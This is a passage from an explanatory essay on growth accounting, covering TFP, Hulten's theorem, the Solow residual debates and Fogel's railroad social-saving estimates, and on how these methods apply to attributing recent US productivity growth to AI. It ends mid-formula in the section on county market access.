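# Separating technology from circumstance when forecasting AI's effect on economic growth

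## How economists divide growth among its causes

Economic growth is the rise over time in what a country produces. Economists have argued since at least the 1950s about how much of it new technology causes. The main difficulty is that other changes that affect growth usually happen while a new technology is spreading. Wars end, people migrate, economies recover from recessions, and poorer countries copy the methods of richer ones. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of railroads, electricity and computers from those of other changes, and they now have to do the same for artificial intelligence.

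The Kansas City Fed calculates that US output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the middle of 2025, compared with 1.2% a year in the 2010s. Generative AI spread over the same years. Alex Bick of the St Louis Fed and colleagues, whose tracker features in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimate that 41% of American workers used it at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Anyone forecasting AI's effect on growth must decide how much of the extra 1.3 percentage points a year to credit to AI. A forecaster who credits all of it will expect much larger gains as adoption spreads, while one who credits none of it has no observed effect to extrapolate from.

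### Labour productivity, capital deepening and TFP

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the official US figures in its quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), by dividing an index of real output (output adjusted for price changes) by an index of the hours worked by everyone, including owners and unpaid family members.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise through capital deepening, which is growth in the equipment, buildings and software available per hour worked. A road crew that swaps its shovels for an excavator moves more earth per hour, even if the excavator is a twenty-year-old design. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Economists calculate TFP growth by taking output growth and subtracting the part that growth in inputs accounts for. In the US, labour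 productivity has grown faster than TFP since 2022. Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), interpret the gap as a sign that workers have better tools but that the wider gains in efficiency have yet to arrive.

Growth accounting means splitting output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and TFP. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, begin with a production function, a formula that links output to inputs. Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is TFP:

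$$Y = A\,L^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

Dividing both sides by L and taking growth rates gives the basic growth-accounting equation:

$$\Delta\ln(Y/L) = \alpha\,\Delta\ln(K/L) + \Delta\ln A$$

Growth in output per hour equals α times growth in capital per hour, plus TFP growth. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Economists can't observe α directly, so they assume that firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. On that assumption, α equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which national accounts record. For long-run comparisons, one third is a good approximation of α.

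Suppose output per hour and capital per hour both rise by 3% in a year. With a capital share of one third, capital deepening contributes 1 percentage point and TFP growth is the remaining 2 points. Economic historians use capital shares between about 0.25 and 0.40, and over that range TFP growth in the example falls from 2.25 points to 1.8.

Official statistics follow the same scheme but add a term for labour composition, which captures changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), US output per hour outside farming grew by 2.2% in 2025, of which 0.9 points came from capital deepening, 0.4 from labour composition and 0.8 from TFP (rounding explains the missing tenth). Labour composition jumped by 2.8% in 2020 because businesses laid off their less skilled workers first during the pandemic, which raised the average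 skill of those still working. An economist who measured labour only in hours would have counted the effect of those layoffs as TFP growth.

Because TFP is a remainder, whatever statisticians measure badly or leave out ends up in it. If they raise their estimate of output growth and leave the inputs unchanged, TFP growth rises by the same amount. Such revisions can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised annualized growth in output per hour for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, almost entirely because of a new output figure. Crafts and Woltjer add the case of a country that opens up new farmland or finds minerals. Output rises while measured labour and capital stay the same, so the accounts wrongly show a burst of technical progress.

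Over short periods, the largest non-technological influence on measured TFP is often utilization, meaning how intensively firms use the workers and machines they already have. In a slump, many firms keep more workers than they need for current output because they expect demand to return, a practice called labour hoarding. When demand returns, the same people in the same buildings produce more, so measured TFP rises even though production methods have not changed.

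### Proximate sources and counterfactuals

Crafts and Woltjer call the terms of the equation the "proximate sources" of growth, and Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, describes the exercise as a preliminary step towards finding the fundamental causes. The distinction matters because forecasters want to know what would have happened without the technology, and a split of 1 point for capital and 2 points for TFP does not show that.

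The example above shows why. Suppose that TFP growth had been zero. Capital per hour growing at 3% would then have added only 1% a year to output per hour, so capital would have piled up faster than output and each new machine would have earned less than the last. Sooner or later firms would have stopped adding them. In the simplest growth models capital per hour ends up growing at the same rate as output per hour, call it g, so that g = αg + TFP growth, or

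$$g = \frac{\text{TFP growth}}{1-\alpha} = \frac{2\%}{2/3} = 3\%$$

On this reading the whole 3% depends on TFP, although the accounts credit TFP with two thirds of it.

Growth accounting can also credit technology with growth that came from investment. In some of the models that Barro reviews, producers learn by investing, and what one firm learns soon helps all the others. Capital's weight should then be α + β, where β measures the spillover, and the usual calculation leaves β times the growth of capital in the residual. If hours are constant and β is 0.2, then 0.6 of the 2 points of "TFP" in the example came from investment. The same figures fit both explanations, so economists need evidence from outside growth accounting to choose between them.

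A confounder is another cause that changes alongside the technology and could produce the same growth. Suppose a firm has ten workers, nine who produce $100 an hour and one who produces $40, for an average of $94. If the least productive worker leaves, average output per hour rises more than 6%, to $100, though nobody has become better at the job. Something similar may have happened across the US economy while AI was spreading, since tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low.

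Forecasters can't observe how fast the economy would grow without the effect they are forecasting, so they assume a baseline, usually an average or a trend from some earlier period. The choice of period can determine how much growth is left to explain. US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is 0.8 points above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but only 0.1 points above the 2.2% average since 1947. The 2007 to 2019 cycle began with a financial crisis, so it may not represent what the 2020s would have looked like without AI.

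### From a cost saving to a contribution to growth

Growth accountants start from the whole economy and work down to a remainder. Economists can also start from the technology, ask what it saves the people who use it, and add up. The rule for the adding up is Hulten's theorem. The economist Evsey Domar proposed the weights in 1961, and Hulten (1978) proved that they were the right ones for an economy with undistorted markets. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, gives a compact version:

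$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TFP}}{\mathrm{TFP}} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{dA_i}{A_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{sales of producer } i}{\text{GDP}}$$

The term on the right of the sum is the proportional improvement in one producer's productivity, and λ is that producer's Domar weight. Sales here include sales to other businesses. In an economy where a mill sells $60 of flour to a bakery and the bakery sells $100 of bread to households, GDP is $100, the value of the bread. The bakery's Domar weight is 1 and the mill's is 0.6. If the bakery learns to make 10% more bread from the same flour and labour, GDP rises by 10%, even though the bakery adds only $40 of value. If the mill becomes 10% more productive, GDP rises by about 6%. The weights add up to more than 1 because the flour is counted in both the mill's sales and the bakery's.

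In a competitive economy a producer's sales equal its costs, so the rule is simpler for a technology that lowers the cost of particular tasks. The technology's contribution to TFP is its share of costs times the proportional cost saving. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses this form, multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Suppose businesses spend $5 of every $100 on some set of office tasks, and a new program cuts the cost of those tasks by a fifth, to $4. The workers and machines that the other dollar used to hire can now produce about a dollar's worth of something else, because a dollar is what other employers would pay for them. The economy gets about 1% more from the same inputs (5% × 20%). If the program takes ten years to spread, TFP grows about 0.1 percentage points faster each year for those ten years, then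 returns to its previous growth rate.

Treating a dollar saved as a dollar of new output assumes that markets are undistorted. Each input must earn the value of what it produces, with no monopoly or tax driving the two apart, and people who lose one task must find another. Output doesn't rise at all if the displaced workers stay unemployed, and it rises by more than a dollar if they move into an industry where a monopolist had been holding production down.

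The theorem is also a first-order approximation, so it is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem gives the same estimated loss of output for a 10% fall in productivity in either, though most people would expect a large power failure to do more damage than trouble at a retailer. A second-order correction raised their estimate of the output lost to the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

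For improvements, the correction often goes the other way. If tasks with a Domar weight of 5% became a thousand times as productive and their weight stayed at 5% throughout, output would end up about 41% higher. But if the economy needs those tasks in fixed proportion to everything else, it can save at most the 5% it used to spend on them, so output would rise by about 5%. Forecasts of very large effects from AI depend partly on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

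Hulten's theorem also leaves out the investment that higher productivity causes. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, stress that the immediate effect of a productivity gain is smaller than its full effect, because the gain raises the return on new capital and firms invest more over the following years. In the simple model above, with a capital share of one third, a 1% gain in TFP eventually raises output per hour by 1.5%. Two forecasters who agree on how AI affects costs can therefore publish different numbers if one reports TFP and the other reports output per hour.

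### How attribution goes wrong

An attribution error is crediting a technology with more or less growth than it caused.

The oldest such error is to treat the residual, or total factor productivity (TFP), as technology. Robert Solow's 1957 finding that technical change accounted for seven eighths of the growth in US output per hour from 1909 to 1949 invited this reading, and economists have argued over it since. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, writes that people almost always equate the residual with technical change and are generally wrong to. He repeats an older description of it as a "measure of our ignorance", because it combines the effects of innovation with measurement error and omitted variables. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US TFP growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and it is hard to believe that technology advanced about half as fast in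 the second year.

The residual can also understate technology's contribution to growth. When firms pay for research or buy newly invented machines, much of the gain is counted as growth in capital, and TFP may barely rise. An analyst who looked only at TFP during a boom in data-centre construction could wrongly conclude that AI had not raised output per hour.

Another error is to conclude that AI use raised productivity just because the two rose together. Their joint rise is a reason to look for a link, and Kansas City Fed researchers have found that industries reporting more AI use tended to grow faster. But they warn that causality can run both ways and that other things may change along with adoption. For example, a firm that is already growing quickly has the money and staff to try new software.

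One way to check whether a technology was big enough to have caused the growth attributed to it is to multiply the share of workers who use it, the share of their hours they use it for, and the share of that time it saves. If 41% of workers use AI for 5% of their hours and save a fifth of that time, the total saving is about 0.4% of all hours. If they use it for 20% of their hours and save 30% of that time, the saving is about 2.5%. The figures for hours of use and time saved are invented, but they show how little can be inferred from the adoption rate alone.

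Forecasters make the last error when they count a technology twice because their baseline already includes it. The 2.2% average since 1947 includes whatever computers and the internet added to output per hour. Someone who adds half a point to that average for AI, to get 2.7%, is assuming that AI comes on top of the usual flow of inventions. If AI is instead this decade's share of that flow, the right forecast is nearer 2.2%. A baseline drawn from 2022 to 2025 has the same fault more directly, since it includes any growth that AI caused in those years.

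## How much of US growth from 1909 to 1949 was technology

The best-known estimate is still the one the MIT economist Robert Solow published in 1957. Output per hour in the private non-farm economy had roughly doubled in forty years, and he attributed seven eighths of the rise to technology and one eighth to capital. Economists have been revising the split ever since, mostly by changing what they count as an input.

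### How Solow got seven eighths

Solow used the basic growth-accounting equation to calculate each year's growth in A, the TFP term, from annual data on output per hour, capital per hour and capital owners' share of income. He set A to 1 in 1909 and compounded the yearly changes, which brought it to 1.809 in 1949.

Output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275 over the same period, in 1939 prices. Solow divided the 1949 figure by 1.809 and got $0.705, his estimate of what an hour of work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the methods of 1909. By this estimate, capital added about 8 cents of the 65-cent rise, and the shift in A added the other 57 cents, or seven eighths.

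Technology's share of the growth depends on whether the added capital is valued at 1909 or 1949 methods. Solow used 1909 methods, which gives technology seven eighths. At 1949 methods, the same capital adds about 15 cents, because each machine added more output by then, and technology's share falls to 77%. Splitting the growth rates instead of the cents gives 83%. Solow's figure is therefore at the high end of what his data support, but capital's share is smaller than technology's in every case.

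Moses Abramovitz of Stanford had found much the same a year earlier in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956), using a longer period and a simpler method. He compared 1869–78 with 1944–53. Net output per head had quadrupled, while hours worked per head had fallen by 6% and capital per head had tripled. Giving labour three times the weight of capital, he calculated that total inputs per head had risen by 14% with both inputs measured relative to the 1920s, or by 44% with both measured relative to the 1870s. Both increases are far too small to explain the quadrupling of output per head.

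Solow knew that the remainder would include anything that shifted the production function, but his summary called it technical change. Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance". He pointed out that the workforce had moved towards the ages at which people produce most, and that spending on schooling, health and research raised later output without counting as investment. A much larger economy may also have let firms specialise more, in which case the growth of inputs had itself raised productivity.

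### Shrinking the residual

Economists went on to study the items on Abramovitz's list. Starting in 1962, Edward Denison used the pay gap between more and less educated workers to measure the quality of labour, and he estimated the gain from people leaving low-productivity farms and self-employment for wage jobs. *The Search for the Sources of Growth* (Abramovitz 1993) reports that Denison's adjustments reduced the crude residual from 83% to 44% of the growth in output per hour from 1929 to 1982.

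The education adjustment was based on data. Denison also attributed about half of what then remained to economies of scale, but Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, says that Denison had no way of justifying this.

Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches went much further in 1967. They argued that if economists measured inputs properly, the residual should nearly disappear. Earlier researchers had measured capital by adding up the value of buildings and machines. Jorgenson and Griliches mainly changed this by weighting each type by what it would cost to rent for a year, roughly the interest on its price plus the value it loses. At a 5% interest rate, a $1,000 machine that loses 30% of its value each year rents for about $350, while $1,000 worth of a building that loses 2% rents for about $70. If firms shift $1,000 from buildings to machines, the value of the capital stock is unchanged,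 but the services it provides rise by $280 a year. Under the older method, the extra output would have looked like TFP.

They also adjusted for education, much as Denison had, and for how hard firms ran their machines, which they inferred from electricity use. Crafts reports that the changes together cut estimated US TFP growth for 1945 to 1965 from 1.6% a year to 0.1%.

Denison replied to Jorgenson and Griliches in 1972, and Hulten summarises the exchange. The two sets of results differed partly because they covered different years and partly because of the electricity adjustment. An adjustment for the business cycle should roughly cancel out between two years at the same stage of the cycle, but this one showed machine use rising from one such year to the next. When Denison removed it and put both studies on the same dates, the Jorgenson-Griliches residual was far from zero. Their treatment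 of capital has lasted better than their estimate of the residual, and Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, describes that treatment as the modern form of the method, the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses.

According to Basu's (2012) slides, *Neoclassical Growth Accounting is a Mug's Game!*, capital accumulation was estimated in 1957 to explain 20% of long-run growth per person, and decades of remeasurement raised that to more than 80%. The published US accounts support a figure that high only for some years. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, inputs account for 83% of the growth in output per hour from 1979 to 1990, but 36% from 1948 to 1973 and 48% over the whole of 1948 to 1996. Figures in Boppart and Li (2021), *Productivity slowdown*, imply 45% for 1996 to 2004 and 68% for 2005 to 2019. Inputs tend to have a large share when growth is slow, because TFP growth varies more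 than investment does.

### Was Solow's period typical?

Crafts and Woltjer report growth accounts for several countries on a common basis. The shares below are TFP growth divided by growth in output per hour. TFP here is measured as Solow did, without adjusting for education.

| | 1890–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1974 | 1974–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| France | 74% | 86% | 74% | 61% |
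| Germany | 73% | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 76% | 75% | 55% | 64% |
| Japan | 36% | 53% | 65% | 55% |

Crafts and Woltjer call the US share for 1913 to 1950 an outlier. It is the highest of the four US shares, though France's was higher in the same years. The US stood out more for its crude TFP growth, which was 2.7% a year, compared with 2.1% in France and 1.1% in both Germany and Britain. The period includes the Depression and two world wars, and economists still disagree about how the Second World War affected productivity.

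Solow's fraction did not hold in the century before his period or in the decades after it. In Abramovitz's figures for the US, TFP accounted for about half of the growth in output per hour from 1800 to 1855, a third from 1855 to 1890, about four fifths from 1929 to 1966, and a little over half from 1966 to 1989.

### Capital that technology brings with it

Both Solow's 20% for capital and the later 80% treat investment as a separate cause of growth. In the previous section's example of 3% growth, though, all of the growth depended on TFP, because capital per hour ended up growing as fast as output per hour. To see why capital would keep pace, start from Y = AK^αL^(1−α), divide both sides by Y^α, and solve for output per hour:

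$$\frac{Y}{L} = A^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\left(\frac{K}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

Boppart and Li compare countries using a version of this equation in which the term on the right is capital per unit of output. This ratio tends to settle down. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output each year, 5% of its capital wears out and its output grows by 3%. Capital settles at 2.5 times output, because 20% of output is then just enough to replace the capital that wears out and expand the stock by 3%. If the ratio were higher, investment would be too small to keep capital growing as fast as output, and the ratio would fall.

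Once the ratio of capital to output (K/Y) is constant, only total factor productivity (TFP, or A) can raise output per hour. When capital's share of income (α) is one third, the exponent on A is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5, so 1% TFP growth supports 1.5% growth in output per hour. Growth accountants would record the extra half point as capital deepening. In this model, capital deepening's share of growth always ends up equal to α, whatever the saving rate.

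Solow attributed one eighth of the growth in output per hour to capital, well below the one third expected if capital had kept up with output. His measure of technology, A, grew by about 1.5% a year, enough to support growth of 2.2% a year in output per hour, but the actual figure was 1.8%. On this reading, technology explains more than all of the growth, and a falling ratio of capital to output offset part of its effect. Basu concludes that within the standard model the residual accounted for 100% of long-run growth in 1957 and still did in 2012. Remeasurement moved growth from the residual's direct effect to its indirect effect through capital accumulation.

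The same calculation raises the share of the recent slowdown attributed to TFP. Boppart and Li find that growth in output per hour fell by 1.9 percentage points between 1996–2004 and 2005–2019. TFP growth fell by 1.4 points, or 71% of the slowdown. Multiplying the fall in TFP growth by 1.5 gives slightly more than the whole slowdown.

The result applies only after capital has had time to adjust. With the numbers above, the capital ratio closes about 5% of its remaining gap each year and takes about 13 years to get halfway, so a ten-year forecast that includes the full extra half point from the start is too high. Investment also changes for reasons unrelated to technology, such as taxes, interest rates, wars and optimism. Attributing all capital deepening to technology would therefore also be an error, the opposite of the one Basu criticizes.

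### Inputs and technology that depend on each other

Looking back in 1993, Abramovitz made a more basic criticism of growth accounting. Growth accountants add up the contributions of capital, education and TFP as though each would have been the same without the others. He thought this was false and used nineteenth-century America to show why.

Taken at face value, the accounts imply that TFP grew 0.2% a year before 1855 and 0.36% a year from then to 1890. Technical progress would then have added very little to growth, and nothing if better education or larger markets also helped. Abramovitz and Paul David concluded that the technology of the time was capital-using. It raised the productivity of machines more than that of labour, and firms could adopt it only by investing heavily, so growth accountants recorded its effect on growth as capital deepening.

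The division of income provides some evidence that technology was capital-using. If firms can't easily substitute machines for workers, extra capital per worker quickly becomes less valuable, and the owners' share of income should fall. In Abramovitz's data, capital per hour grew throughout the nineteenth century, yet capital's share rose from 0.34 in the first half to 0.45 in the second. Something must have kept up the value of capital, and capital-using technology would have that effect. Crafts repeats the accounts for 1835 to 1890 on the assumption that capital and labour were poor substitutes, using values suggested by Abramovitz and David. This raises estimated TFP growth from 0.24% to 0.9% a year.

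Investment also affects technology. When firms buy machines faster, more of the latest designs are in use, so measured TFP rises. In 1963, Solow tried to allow for this by assuming that each year's machines were 5% better than the last. With an output elasticity of 0.36, this implies that technical change accounted for 1.8 percentage points a year from 1929 to 1957, about 70% of the growth in output per hour.

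Growth accountants have a partial answer. Crafts and Woltjer regard this as a problem for interpreting the numbers, and most of the calculations stand. Abramovitz, too, was willing to use the accounts as a starting point. But if two causes depend on each other, no single split between them is correct. The gap between 8 cents and 15 cents in Solow's data is a small example, because that part of the gain required both the new capital and the new methods.

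### The accounting identity

Other critics say that Solow's calculation could hardly have come out differently. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, begin with a definition from the national accounts. The value of output, V, equals wages plus profits:

$$V = wL + rJ$$

Here w is the hourly wage, L is hours, r is the average rate of profit and J is the value of the capital stock. Write a for labour's share of income, and use a hat for a growth rate. The definition then implies

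$$\hat V = a\hat w + (1-a)\hat r + a\hat L + (1-a)\hat J$$

Moving the two input terms to the left leaves Solow's residual:

$$\hat V - a\hat L - (1-a)\hat J = a\hat w + (1-a)\hat r$$

So the residual is always equal to a weighted average of the growth in wages and in the profit rate. Nobody has assumed anything about technology or competition. If the income shares happen to be constant, the growth equation adds up over time to

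$$V = \left(B\,w^{a}r^{1-a}\right)L^{a}J^{1-a}$$

where B is a constant. This has exactly the form of the production function in the previous section, with the bracket in the place of A. Solow had divided output per hour by his A and plotted the result against capital per hour, and the curves he fitted had correlations of 0.99. Felipe and McCombie say that a near-perfect fit was inevitable.

Anwar Shaikh made the point in 1974 with invented data for output and capital per worker that spelled out the word HUMBUG on a graph. He gave them the same profit shares as Solow's data and ran them through Solow's procedure, and a production function fit them extremely well. Solow replied by fitting the function to Shaikh's data directly, assuming that technology improved along a straight line. The function explained only about half of 1% of the variation. Solow argued that real data pass this test,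 unlike nonsense data. Shaikh answered in 1980 that the straight line had caused the poor fit. When he replaced it with a wavier curve that followed wages and profits, the function fit well again.

The identity also gives a reason for the size of the residual. Suppose the profit rate is steady, as it roughly was in the US in Solow's period, and income shares are steady too. Wages must then grow as fast as output per hour, and the residual is a times that growth. Since a was 0.70 to 0.75, TFP was bound to be about three quarters of the growth in output per hour.

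Shaikh's argument shows that a good fit is not evidence for the production function, but it seems to cast less doubt on the residual. If real wages and the return on capital both rise, the same inputs must be yielding more than before, whatever one thinks about production functions. Jorgenson and Griliches used the equality between the value of output and payments to inputs as a second way to calculate TFP, from prices instead of quantities, and economic historians use it to check their data. The steady profit rate also suggests that methods were improving, because in the standard theory, adding capital with unchanged methods should have lowered it.

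Felipe and McCombie would reject that last step because it relies on the theory they dispute. They believe the residual can at best describe changes in the distribution of income. Their claim that a whole economy is unlikely to have a well-defined production function is well supported. Franklin Fisher showed that such a function requires every firm to have nearly the same technology, and Hulten accepts that the conditions are very restrictive. The numbers can still be used as an index of output per unit of input, but interpreting that index as technology requires other evidence.

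### Correcting for utilization

Utilization is a more practical problem, and economists have made more progress on it. In 1957, Solow allowed for idle capital by reducing the capital stock in line with unemployment, so if 10% of workers were unemployed, he counted 10% of machines as idle. This doesn't correct for labour hoarding, when firms keep workers they aren't fully using, because those workers still have jobs.

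Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published the standard correction in 2006. No statistical agency records effort, so the three economists looked for something observable that moves with it. When orders jump, a firm can't instantly hire people or build a plant, so it asks its existing workers to stay longer and work harder, and it runs its machines for more of the day. A sensible firm does all of these at once, because each becomes more expensive the further it is pushed. The length of the working week is recorded, so it can serve as a proxy for effort and machine use.

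They then estimated an equation for each industry, of the form

$$\Delta y = \gamma\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta h + \Delta z$$

Δy is the growth of output, Δx is the growth of measured inputs, Δh is the growth of hours per worker, and Δz is the remainder, which is technology. The coefficient γ allows for economies of scale, and β converts a change in hours per worker into a change in utilization.

β is hard to estimate because technology itself affects how many hours firms want. Basu, Fernald and Kimball therefore used changes in hours caused by oil prices, military spending and monetary policy, which presumably have little to do with an industry's technology in the same year. They then added up the industries, using weights similar to Domar's.

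Suppose an industry's output grows by 5% and its inputs by 3%, with no economies of scale, so measured TFP rises by 2%. If the working week lengthens by 1%, and each 1% increase adds β = 1.2 points to TFP growth through higher utilization (an invented value), then utilization accounts for 1.2 points of the rise and technology for the other 0.8.

The correction changes the apparent link between technology and booms as well as the size of the residual. Ordinary TFP rises in booms, which makes it look as if technology causes them. Basu, Fernald and Kimball found that in the year technology improves, hours and investment fall and output barely changes, and that output rises several years later. Crafts and Woltjer describe a similar exercise for the US between the wars, in which Robert Inklaar and colleagues found that hoarded labour and capital biased ordinary growth accounts.

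The correction is only as accurate as the link between hours and effort, which is estimated from past data. If people start working shorter weeks for reasons other than slack, the formula will still count the change as slack and overstate technology's contribution. This is one reason economists disagree about how to interpret the San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted series for the years since 2022.

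Changes in utilization affect measured TFP growth much more over a few years than over forty. If firms used their workers and machines 5% more intensively at the end of a period than at the start, that would add 0.12 points a year to measured TFP growth over Solow's forty years, which barely changes his conclusion. Over three years it would add 1.6 points a year.

### What a forecaster can do with the residual

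Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard macroeconomist, commented on a growth-accounting study of the US by Stephen Oliner, Daniel Sichel and Kevin Stiroh. He wrote that he spent about fifteen minutes a year on the subject, when he taught it. He argued that macroeconomists exist to forecast and to judge policies, and that growth accounting helps little with either. He suggested replacing "multifactor productivity", another name for TFP, with "our ignorance" throughout the study, so that the statement that TFP growth had strengthened became a statement that ignorance had strengthened.

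His complaint about forecasting is largely fair. In Boppart and Li's data, US output per hour grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, and TFP accounted for 1.8 points of that. If output per hour had kept growing at 3.3%, it would have risen by about 65% over the next fifteen years, but it rose by about 23%. The accounts for 1996 to 2004 contained no sign of the slowdown, because they measure TFP as a residual, without a theory of when it will change.

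Crafts and Woltjer defend the method on other grounds. They say it shows researchers where an economy is strong or weak, and so what needs explaining. In the slowdown, it directed attention to TFP because weaker capital deepening accounted for only 30% of the fall. They also value it as a check on excited claims about new technologies, because a technology's share of costs limits what it can add at first. This gives forecasters limited help by ruling out some estimates.

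## What American railroads added to the economy by 1890

Growth accounting gives one remainder for the whole economy and does not show which invention produced it. To measure a single technology, economic historians have instead estimated what it would have cost the country to do without it. They have argued longest about American railroads. Their estimates for 1890 range from under 3% to 27% of national income, although the lowest and highest use the same freight rates.

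### Fogel's test

In the 1950s most historians believed that the American economy could not have grown as it did without railroads. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), the economic historian Robert Fogel set out their evidence before questioning it. Boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52, but railroads carried five times as much as boats in 1889. Chicago had overtaken St Louis because it had better rail connections. Between 1841 and 1850, railroad mileage grew by 160%, lumber output by 150% and pig iron output by 100%.

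Fogel replied that all this showed an association, not a cause. If it costs $5.00 to send a ton of wheat by rail and $5.10 by canal, every shipper will choose the train and the canal will close, but the country will be only 10 cents a ton better off. The fact that railroads replaced canals therefore shows that they were cheaper, but not by how much.

He proposed to measure the gain by its social saving, which is the extra cost of doing without a technology by using the next best alternative, as a share of national income. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, writes the extra cost as

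$$\text{Extra cost} = (P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}) \times Q_{\text{after}}$$

where P is the price before and after the innovation and Q is the quantity people buy once they have it. If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the saving is $2 million.

Fogel applied this to the farm products that Americans shipped in 1890. He estimated what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by river, canal and wagon, and published the full results in a 1964 book. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, give the parts of his estimate:

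| Loss without railroads, 1890 | $ million a year | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer shipping from Midwestern markets to the East and South | 73 | 0.6% |
| Dearer shipping from farms to Midwestern markets | 94 | 0.8% |
| Rent on farmland more than 40 miles from a waterway | 154 | 1.3% |
| Total | 321 | 2.7% |

The long-distance part is small because boats were cheap. Fogel estimated that moving a ton one mile cost 0.49 cents by water and 0.63 cents by rail. More than half of the water figure was his own allowance for lost cargo, slow delivery, frozen winters and public spending on canals.

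Wagons were expensive, at 23.1 cents a ton-mile. A farm might be 10 miles from a railroad and 30 miles from a river, with its market 500 miles away by either route. Loading and unloading each cost 50 cents a ton. By rail, the wagon haul costs $2.31, the train $3.15 and the handling $1.00, for a total of $6.46 a ton. By water, the boat costs only $2.45, but the wagon haul rises to $6.93 and the total to $10.38. The railroad saves this farmer $3.92 a ton because it shortens the wagon haul by 20 miles.

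Fogel assumed that without railroads, farming for the market would stop on land more than 40 miles from a waterway, and he counted all the rent on that land as lost. That rent makes up nearly half of the total in his freight calculation. He also thought that Americans without railroads would have dug more canals, and he mapped a feasible set. Those canals would have removed 30% of the losses in the second and third rows of the table, bringing the total down to about 2.1% of national income.

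### Why Fogel called his figure a ceiling

Fogel argued that his estimate overstated the true loss because people would have adapted. If transport had been more expensive, Americans would have shipped less and grown more of their food near the cities. He kept every shipment as it was, so his estimate included the cost of freight that they would have avoided.

Leunig shows how much the social saving can overstate the gain from cheaper transport. If shipments fall by 1% for each 1% rise in price, the gain is 95% of the social saving when the price falls by 10%, but only 69% when the price halves. Fogel's long-distance shipments would have cost nearly twice as much without railroads, so under the same assumption about demand, the gain is about $50 million rather than his $73 million.

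A social saving also equals the rise in the industry's TFP multiplied by its share of GDP. The method therefore resembles Hulten's theorem and forecasts that multiply AI's cost savings by the share of tasks it affects. Growth accounting gives a higher figure than social saving because it also counts the capital invested in a technology as part of that technology's contribution. By 1890 investors had put about $8 billion into railroads, and Fogel's method assumes that this money would have earned a return elsewhere.

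In *Transport innovation and economic growth* (1969), Paul David disputed the ceiling, stressing that there might be increasing returns to scale. Suppose a plough factory can make 1,000 ploughs a year at $10 each or 2,000 at $8 each. If expensive freight limits the factory to half its market, even farmers who live next door to it pay $2 more for each plough. The freight bill doesn't include that loss because it comes from the higher price of making each plough.

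Fogel defended his method ten years later in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), where he still maintained that holding the volume of freight fixed made his estimate a maximum. This is right for the freight market, but David's objection concerned the industries that use freight, where costs could rise whatever happened to the volume shipped. Fogel's case for the extra canals was stronger. Donaldson and Hornbeck later estimated that the canals' yearly benefits would have exceeded their yearly capital costs, so Americans without railroads would have had good reason to dig them.

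### Why counties with and without track are a poor comparison

Fogel assumed how land values depended on transport. Later researchers could try to estimate this relationship using digital maps and county census data. The obvious way is to compare counties that gained a railroad with counties that did not. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) takes a similar approach, linking county records to a transport database. It attributes at least a quarter, and possibly two thirds or more, of the growth in Midwestern farmland in the 1850s to the railroad.

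Such comparisons have two weaknesses. First, railroad companies chose their routes and may have favoured places that were about to grow anyway. Second, a railroad also changes the counties it misses. If a line reaches one county and a mill worth $10,000 a year moves there from the county next door, the first county gains $10,000 and the second loses $10,000. A researcher who compares them finds a $20,000 effect, although the country as a whole has gained nothing. The comparison can also understate the effect, because a county with no new track benefits if the line makes its neighbours richer and they buy more from it.

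Donaldson and Hornbeck measured each county's "market access", meaning how cheaply it could trade with all the others, weighted by their population. They mapped every railroad, canal, navigable river, lake and sea route, with wagon routes to connect them. To estimate how far a typical farm was from a railroad, they averaged the distances from 200 random points in each county. They then used Fogel's freight rates to find the cheapest route between every pair of counties, which took about 5 million calculations.

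In its simplest form, the market access of county o is

$$MA_o = \sum_{d \neq o} \tau_{od}^{-\theta}\,L_d, \qquad \tau_{od} = 1 + \frac{t_{od}}{P}$$

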